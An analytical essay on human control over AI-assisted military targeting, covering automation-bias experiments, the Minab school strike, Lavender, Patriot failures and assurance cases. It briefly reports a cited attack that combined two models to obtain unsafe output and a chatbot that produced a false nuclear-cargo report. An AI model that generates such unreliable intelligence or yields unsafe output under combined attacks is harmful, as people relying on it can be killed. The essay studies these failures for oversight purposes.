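Suppose software nominates the launcher beside the warehouse. An analyst with real control can see what the nomination is based on, including which image the software used and how old it is. She can check the nomination against evidence that doesn't come from the same model or database, such as a fresh drone pass. She can refuse it, even if her commander wants more targets. If the launcher turns out to be a crane lorry, she can correct the record so that the lorry doesn't reappear on tomorrow's list. If the software starts mistaking crane lorries for launchers across the region, somebody has the authority to switch it off, and the staff can carry on without it.

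An officer can formally approve a strike without any of these abilities. The officer may have full legal authority but no time to look at the image, no second source and no idea why the software ranked this target above others. Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Understanding may be the hardest ability to secure. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* points out that the value of an attack depends on a changing strategic context, and that commanders may be unable to tell how an opaque system took that context into account.

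The usual terms for human control do not capture these differences, and their usage varies. *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses three terms from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. With a human "in the loop", the system stops and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it acts under supervision and a person can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can observe and correct it in time. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations as "on the loop", but under Scharre and Horowitz's definitions they would generally be "in the loop".

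Under ARI's definitions, Maven has a human in the loop because a commander approves each strike. It would still have one if the commander spent only two seconds on each approval. Terms such as "human in the loop" describe who releases the weapon, and they were devised for debates about autonomous weapons. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond those weapons, because bias, system error and speed can also distort people's oversight of software that only makes recommendations.

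### The arithmetic of review

The earlier figure of 72 seconds per decision is an illustration. It combines two separately reported numbers, 20 people and 1,000 recommendations an hour, and no source describes a cell that worked at that rate. If a proper check took ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 recommendations an hour would require 167 people.

The average pace over Iran would have been much easier to handle. A cell of 20 working in two shifts of ten would have 240 working hours a day, or about 42 minutes for each of 340 targets, and about 14 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets on the first day. But these figures count only targets that US forces struck, and reviewers also spend time on nominations they reject. If only 32% of nominations were sound, as in the earlier example of rare targets, the 42 minutes would fall to under 14 per nomination. The Pentagon has not published how many people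 reviewed targets in Iran or how long they took.

Time for review helps only if reviewers have independent evidence to check the tool's nominations against. Suppose that 5% of nominations are wrong and that reviewers with such evidence catch 80% of the errors. Then 1% of all nominations (5% × 20%) would be errors that get through. If the reviewers rely on the same faulty data as the tool, they might catch only 10% of the errors, and the share would rise to 4.5%.

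| Tool's error rate | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors that get through, per 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 2% | 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

An outdated record could produce the low catch rate. If the database lists a school as a barracks, and the building looks like a barracks from above, an analyst will reach the same wrong answer after an hour with the database as after a minute. A second analyst with the same information adds little. The table also shows that a tool with a 2% error rate and weak review lets through more errors than one with a 5% error rate and good review.

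The catch rates here are invented, and the published figures on Maven don't include a real one. A force could measure its own by inserting known false nominations into the queue during exercises and counting how many its reviewers approve.

### Do people defer to the machine?

The most common reason for doubting that human review works is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. ARI, for example, argues that time pressure and bias lead supervisors to merely approve what the machine proposes. But psychologists have also documented algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that they should rely on it. In targeting, a reviewer who rejects a correct identification of a launcher can leave it free to fire.

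Accounts of the Vincennes disaster disagree about what the system reported and whether the crew trusted it too much or too little. Crootof blames the crew's deference to a system that had labelled the airliner as a fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected that identification.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on the subject in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, after participants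 gave a first answer, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some teammates as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the rates show who relied on AI most but only partly show who relied on it too much. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing,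 so many had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong AI advice, as distinct from correct advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could confirm the answer from the picture. Across all trials, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

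This suggests that future officers can resist bad advice when they can check it. The researchers acknowledge that it does not establish military training as the reason. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, with ChatGPT released in between. They had also done much better during practice, getting 77% right compared with the public's 52%.

The study's other main result, that aversion is much more common than automation bias, is weaker. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 or so expected if they had included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If they did include all those rounds, the 44.4% includes cadets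 who were right the first time, received advice that agreed with them and had nothing to change.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often (8.5% against 4.6%) when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Officers who respond to claims about testing can be misled by false ones, so their control over a tool depends partly on whether its supplier tested it honestly.

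*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the experiments closest to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, which summarises the results and is by one of the researchers, says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

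These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI. They are less informative about the quality of review, because participants could approve fewer of the machine's strikes than the human officers' and still approve too many of both. Adding detail until people trust the system as much as an officer is an improvement only if the system deserves that trust. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

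An Australian experiment found that AI labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainee officers decided correctly when to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared, carrying for example a rifle or a camera, and participants clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had correct labels of the kind image-recognition software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none.

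Participants would sometimes have done better to follow the labels. In one series, they were much more likely to make a mistake when the stranger held a camera, which meant shooting someone who posed no threat. The published model implies that, in the clearer footage, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle and 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera. Correct labels did not noticeably help. Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may explain why participants disregarded them, and a sample of 81 could have missed a moderate effect.

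Senior officers' stated attitudes fit this caution. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. But an officer who prefers human control in a survey may still approve a long queue of recommendations without checking them properly when tired.

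A targeting tool may be right for hours before it makes a mistake, and none of these experiments tested that situation. In the aircraft studies the advice was wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. They also note that standing orders could require staff to trust a tool more than it deserves, which would let errors through even if no individual was biased.

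### Proposed remedies

ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages a target. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that cannot wait. The five-second figure comes partly from a laboratory study of drivers taking over from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people could not form even a minimal picture of their situation, and after about seven seconds they gained little more.

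Reading a road is a different task from judging whether a building is a barracks, so the driving study can't show how long a target review should take. ARI also writes that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five seconds. It describes the window as a precondition for oversight, but not a guarantee of it. The rule might still be useful for autonomous weapons, because it would require commanders to justify removing the human decision.

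A five-second rule would do almost nothing if it were applied to target nominations, a use ARI did not intend, because one reviewer could follow it and still approve 720 nominations an hour. A longer minimum would help more, but reviewers could wait out the time without looking at the evidence. Limiting the number of nominations per reviewer would address the workload directly, and would be more effective if reviewers also had to record which independent source they had consulted.

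The best-supported check is to compare the system's output with an independent second source. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and a separate team with separate evidence catches 80% of the rest, a 5% error rate falls to 0.2%. As with paired sensors, it is hard to find sources whose errors are independent. Maven puts many feeds on a single screen, so analysts need to see where each item originally came from before they count it as confirmation.

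Displaying the tool's uncertainty can help reviewers spend their time where errors are most likely, but how much it helps depends on how well the tool's confidence is calibrated. Suppose that 20 reviewers receive 1,000 nominations in an hour, 50 of them wrong. They spend six minutes on each of the 100 nominations with the lowest confidence and 40 seconds on each of the others, and catch 80% of the errors in the first group but only 10% in the second. If the low-confidence group contains 40 of the errors, they miss 17 in total. If the tool is overconfident and that group contains only 10 of the errors, they miss 38.

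Explanations have a similar weakness. According to the review by Romeo and Conti, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A fluent explanation of why a building is probably a barracks may only make a mistake more convincing, so a reviewer needs facts that could show the nomination to be wrong, such as the date of the image or a conflicting report.

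Training may help, but the evidence for it is weaker than its advocates suggest. The cadets' results are encouraging, but something other than training may explain them. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the effect of a little knowledge, a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI among people who had been sceptical. Training probably works best if it covers the particular tool, including the terrain and objects on which it fails. Developers must measure these limits before operators can learn them. ARI proposes that suppliers provide a document listing such weaknesses, along with the uses for which the system has not been certified.

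A manual override is essential, but merely adding one can create a false sense of security. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado after its operator had less than ten seconds to decide. ARI recounts that the Army then kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the launchers could fire. In the later Patriot incident involving a US Navy jet, a tactical director took that step by ordering launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The order automatically triggered an engagement, which the director either did not know or did not remember it would do.

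A decision-support tool fires no weapons, but switching it off leaves staff to do its work. If 20 people do work that once took 2,000, they cannot take it over manually in the middle of a campaign, so commanders will hesitate to stop a tool they suspect of making errors. Units would need to rehearse working without it, keep older records accessible and accept a slower pace while engineers investigate.

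### The cost of waiting

The obvious reply to all these remedies is that delay also costs lives. A launcher that analysts are still checking may fire on a town or drive into a tunnel. ARI, despite its proposal, accepts that faster decisions can bring a real military advantage, and that autonomous systems can keep working when an enemy jams their communications. Against an incoming missile there may be no time for any useful review. People then have to exercise control beforehand, by deciding where the system may operate, what it may shoot at and when someone must switch it off.

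This argument is strong for missile defence but applies to only some of the targets in an air campaign. A factory will still be there tomorrow, and so will a building that an old database lists as a barracks. Taking another hour to check whether children now use that building usually does little harm. Review time could therefore depend on how soon the target might disappear or do harm, and on how many people a mistake would kill. A single deadline for every nomination would either rush the checks on buildings or delay strikes on launchers.

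A faster pace can also lead to far more destruction, even if every nomination is correct and a commander checks each one carefully. Shereshevsky points out that the law of armed conflict permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

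Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is unclear whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. One remedy he discusses is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, but he warns that this could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians. Still, his argument shows that reviewers of individual targets never get to decide how many targets a campaign should have.

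### Whether to judge the tool or the team

C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College thinks armed forces focus too much on the reliability of AI models. In *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), he proposes that they aim for a good "fit" between the whole human-machine team and its operating environment. He accepts that reliability works reasonably well as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, since people can in principle verify its answers and retrain it, but he finds the standard inadequate for systems that write plans or predict what an enemy will do.

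Pfaff's reason is that there may be no correct answer to compare such outputs with. The best available plan can still fail, and another can succeed because of luck or a spurious pattern in the data. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call a problem with a right answer a puzzle and one without a right answer a mystery. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a puzzle, while whether destroying it will make the enemy negotiate is a mystery.

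For mysteries, he proposes that commanders repeatedly ask whether the team perceives the relevant facts accurately and intelligibly, whether it produces plausible explanations of them, and whether it revises its view when events don't go as expected. A staff might do well on the first question and badly on the third if its software described enemy movements correctly but everyone kept using a prediction that had already failed.

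Pfaff also relies on an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that control can get worse as AI improves, because people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails and lose the skills they would need to replace it. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable. The table above shows when that would be true. If a tool's error rate falls from 5% to 2% while the catch rate drops from 80% to 10%, the errors that get through rise from 10 to 18 per 1,000. If the error rate falls to 1% instead, 9 get through, slightly fewer than at the start. Greater reliability is harmful only if people's vigilance declines faster than the tool improves, and most experiments with military participants have not measured how vigilance changes over time.

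This is a good reason to test tools together with their users, but it does not remove the need for a reliability standard. The share of false nominations that a team approves is a failure rate, which testers can measure under stated conditions. They can assess much of what Pfaff calls fit in the same way. Plans also contain puzzles. If a language model recommends an airstrike because an armoured battalion is moving north, the staff can check whether the battalion exists, where it is and which way it is going, even though nobody can calculate the probability that the plan is wise.

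Fit is also easier to claim than reliability, because Pfaff sets no threshold for it. He compares trust in such a system to an animal's trust in its senses, and says that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison works for a staff that tries out ideas about an enemy's intentions and drops the bad ones, but it works badly for deciding what to bomb, where a wrong choice can kill people who were never a threat. For target nominations, fit should be an additional requirement that a team must meet after its tool has passed a reliability test.

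## What wartime failures and near misses show

No armed force has published the share of errors that its reviewers catch, so the public evidence on how AI targeting systems fail in war consists of individual cases. A failure may come from the data, the model, how a screen or document presents the result, the human check, the pace of operations or a commander's decision. Most of the known cases involve several of these at once, so those involved can each blame someone else.

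### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cited UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168. The fullest account, Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. That toll would make the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

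The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, and a preliminary review in early March also found that it had. The evidence that US missiles hit the school is about as strong as it can be without an official admission. The causes are less certain, because nearly everything known about them comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry.

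The full inquiry began in March. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said that by September the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for several months. In October Bloomberg also reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

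The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. It also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The findings are not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Washington denies the claims.

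### How the school became a target

The error began with an outdated entry in a targeting database. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between the two to between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

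O'Connor includes "ignored warnings" among the causes that US officials have given to the press. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the 2019 note, "ignored" may be the wrong word, since the people who prepared the strike may never have received the note. Training and discipline might help with staff who disregard warnings, but this note would have reached the people preparing the strike only if the two systems had been linked.

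Maven seems to have been involved later. Staff entered the site into the software with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. On this account, Maven gave priority to an entry that people had supplied with the wrong label. It did not discover the school or mistake its roof for that of a barracks. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses that no available reporting shows that AI decided on the attack by itself. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this is not a finding of the inquiry.

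Former military officials went further in March, telling Semafor that humans and not AI were to blame because people had supplied the stale data. The officials from the inquiry agree about the data and add that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Their reliance differs from the automation bias measured in the aircraft experiments, in which people see a machine's wrong answer and accept it. These staff apparently took the absence of a warning as reassurance, although nobody had requested warnings from the software.

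Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for supplying the data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may well be right about its obligations, but evaluators testing reliability would still have to count the system's recommendation of a school as a failure, because its job was to recommend military targets.

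After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many or how often they raised false alarms. If the functions work, the missing check was technically possible before the strike. Larry Lewis, whose research on Afghanistan supplied the misidentification figure discussed earlier, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

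Claude's role in the strike is unknown. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes within Maven, but nobody has shown publicly that it did either for this site. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had played. If that is still the case, Anthropic cannot check Claude's output for mistakes or correct them in a later version.

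Human checks were weaker than they had been a few years earlier. After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less risky ways to strike. Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team fell from ten to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team. The officials could not say whether a review, which was customary but not compulsory, would have raised doubts, but it would have had a fair chance of doing so, given the playground and the website.

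The effect of tempo is harder to judge. The administration wanted an opening assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and officials said this order left less time to finalise targets. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes in Maven. That work includes judging how each target serves the aims of the operation, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent verifying the school. There was a military reason for speed in the last days of February, but somebody could have corrected the record during the preceding seven years without delaying any strike.

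### A chatbot and a Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war, a US intelligence report circulated claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The fullest retelling is The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

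An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepted signals with public information and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, learned that a chatbot had helped produce it, and called off the operation.

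This account rests on four anonymous sources. There is no official account, because neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the underlying intelligence originated answered CNN's questions. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It also could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, which leaves open whether the chatbot invented the finding or misread an item with both civilian and nuclear uses. The retellings also disagree about who made the most quoted remarks, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Outlook India attributes them to one source, while The Indian Express attributes them to two.

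If the account is accurate, the model made the first error, the analyst missed it, and the report's format then made it harder to notice. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report looked like any other, so commanders treated it as accurate. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with the relevant lines of the manifest beside it, would have shown readers what to check.

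A better model might have read the manifest correctly. But ships carrying nuclear weapons components are so rare that even an accurate model would produce mostly false alarms, as it would with rare military targets. Such an alarm justifies looking for more evidence before deciding whether to launch aircraft.

People did stop the operation, and advocates of human review can fairly count it as a success, but one case is weak evidence of how often such review succeeds. CNN's sources said that AI tools had produced similar false results elsewhere in the intelligence community, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust them without enough scrutiny. Officials also described pressure to produce intelligence faster and said that no single set of standards governed how analysts verify AI output.

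### The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

Official investigators have examined the failures of the Patriot air-defence system in far more detail than anyone has published about Maven, although Patriot is not a decision-support tool and did not learn from data. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. A 1992 Government Accountability Office report traced the failure to a rounding error.

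The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer stored a value that was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the count had reached 3.6 million, and the error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Patriot battery predicts where a missile will appear next and searches only that region. A timing error of a third of a second shifted the region by 687 metres, so the battery searched the wrong area and never fired.

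The designers had expected Patriot batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. The error was harmless in that use, but the system failed when it was operated outside those conditions. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks earlier. The Army wrote a correction and warned units about "very long run times", but did not say how long that meant. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the failure.

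In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. The system mistook the Navy jet for a ballistic missile and the Tornado for a radar-homing missile. The British inquiry found several contributing causes: the system's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, the battery lacked full communications with its headquarters, and the Patriot crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, compared with ten seconds in the ARI account, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

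The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were wrong. They shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. A commander deciding whether to trust an alert needs something close to the 18% figure, while the rate per sortie matters more to a pilot deciding whether to fly.

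### Lavender and the Israeli military's reply

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published claims by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that reportedly marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war a reviewer typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Confirming a target's sex would not show whether a man had been listed by mistake.

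In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military rejected this description and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and the military's own directives. Software could both cross-reference sources and score people, so the two accounts of the technology may differ less than they appear to. The two accounts of human verification cannot both describe usual practice, although a busy unit may skip checks that a directive requires. Neither side has released records that would resolve the disagreement.

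The claimed error rate of 10%, though often repeated, is also uncertain. The officers said it came from a manual check of several hundred names. If the sample was 300, the true rate could be between about 7% and 13% because of sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The definition of an error matters more than the sample size. One source told +972 that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A checker who used the same broad definition of a militant would have marked such people as correctly identified, and the true error rate would then be higher than the one reported.

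If the officers are right, Lavender differs from the other cases because commanders knew about the errors and accepted them. A more accurate model would have put fewer wrong names on the list. But commanders who tolerate a 10% error rate can respond to a better model by lowering the threshold for inclusion, which produces a longer list with the same share of mistakes.

### Which changes would have prevented the failures

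The causes are compared below, using the officers' disputed account for Lavender and the anonymous accounts for the 2026 cases.

| Case | Where the error began | Why it got through | Change most likely to have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | Outdated database record | Staff expected a software check that did not exist; no civilian-harm review; little time | Linking the 2019 note to the database, or comparing the record with recent images |
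| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot's reading of the cargo | Analyst missed it; standard format hid its origin; later readers caught it | A better model, or a check of the manifest before release |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error in the software | Running time far beyond the design; vague warning | Regular restarts, or a faster software correction |
| Allied aircraft, 2003 | Misclassification by the system | Crews inclined to trust it; faults in identification and communications | Better classification, and a second source before firing |
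| Lavender, from 2023 | Loose definitions and errors in the model | Very short review; commanders accepted the errors | Stricter criteria and a review of the evidence itself |

Better models or software would have helped in every case except possibly Minab. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but raising that to 95% would not have corrected the school's record. A model built to compare old records with new images might have caught the error. At Minab, paying someone to build that check would have been more useful than buying a more capable model for the existing task.

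Fresher data was essential only at Minab, where the US government already had the correct information. More time for review would have helped there only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the database. Slower review would probably have saved the Tornado, and a closer look did stop the boarding of the Chinese ship. At Dhahran, more time would have made no difference, because the battery never displayed a target for its crew to review.

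### Why there is no overall failure rate

These cases came to light because many children died, allied aircrew died or someone talked to a reporter, so they are not a random sample. A missile strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot may never attract attention. Near misses are even harder to count, since an analyst who rejects a bad target nomination has no reason to tell the public.

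One school known to have been struck by mistake, out of 13,000 targets struck, gives a minimum error rate of 0.008%. If outsiders learn of one wrong target in ten, the true number would be about ten, and if they learn of one in 200, it would be about 200, or 1.5% of targets struck. Nobody outside the military knows which is closer. The 13,000 also excludes rejected nominations and missed targets.

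The Pentagon could usefully estimate the error rate without examining every strike. Suppose inspectors chose 1,000 of the 13,000 targets at random, compared each with independent evidence and found 10 wrong. The error rate would be about 1%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Ordinary battle damage assessment does not provide this estimate, because analysts can confirm that a missile destroyed the intended building without checking whether it was the right target. A proposed incident-reporting programme would record known failures, but calculating an error rate also requires a count of the uses that went well.

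Even an error rate for the whole campaign would not show whether AI had raised or lowered it. Inspectors would also need to know which targets the software had nominated or ranked, and to compare them with similar targets that people had chosen without it. Lewis told O'Connor that a force that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot say whether its tools are making things better or worse.

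## What commercial tests leave unproved for military use

A buyer without failure records from the field has to rely on tests run before deployment. For frontier models, most published results come from the developers and from academic benchmarks, whose designers mainly had programmers, office workers and consumers in mind. Writing out the whole argument for trusting a tool, which engineers call an assurance case, makes it clearer how much of this evidence applies to targeting.

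### An assurance case for a nomination tool

An assurance case is a structured document that uses explicit argument to connect evidence to claims about a system. As Richard and colleagues describe it, the claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use, and the evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in the field. The researchers worry most about cases with clear claims and plenty of evidence but no sound argument, because these look like assurance without providing it.

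Suppose a headquarters wants a software tool to nominate truck-mounted launchers as targets. The main claim for the tool might be that in one named region, with the sensors now available and for the next 90 days, the tool and its reviewers together will let through no more than 10 wrong nominations per 1,000. Measurements such as the 5% error rate and 80% catch rate in the earlier example could support this claim. There must also be evidence that testers measured the reviewers on the kind of error the tool makes. If the testers planted obvious mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, but the tool actually mistakes crane lorries for launchers, both measurements could be accurate and the main claim still false.

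The headquarters would need other claims too, and commercial results support them unevenly.

| Claim | What commercial results can support | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recognises launchers in this region | The model handles images or text well in general | Error rates on local data from the sensors in use |
| It withstands deception | The model resists some common forms of manipulation | Trials with decoys, false reports and poisoned data |
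| It works when connections fail | Very little | Trials with slow, broken and jammed links |
| It answers lawful requests | How often the model refuses harmful requests | Refusal rates on real military tasks |
| Reviewers catch its errors | Very little | Trials with trained staff at a realistic pace |
| The tested version is the one in use | The developer's version number | A record of every change, including stored memory |

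Commercial and military testing methods differ most on the claim about reviewers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that military operational testing measures whether a system can accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in its planned environment. A commercial benchmark usually involves no such personnel and no mission.

Developers of frontier models publish a system card with most major releases, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. This evidence is useful, but it covers the model alone, whereas a headquarters uses a model inside Maven, connected to military databases and working under instructions that another company wrote. Such additions can change the results a great deal. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker obtained unsafe output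 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time using either model alone. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a command system, but it shows why a buyer can't assume that a system is safe because its parts are.

It is also easy to read too much into benchmark scores. Figures from *HalluLens*, a test of how often language models make things up, were still circulating in August 2026. Bang and colleagues published it in April 2025, after testing 13 models, including GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3, and open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. In one part, the models answered short factual questions based on Wikipedia articles, using only their memory. GPT-4o declined to answer about 4% of the questions and got about 45% of the rest wrong, which is about 43% of all questions.

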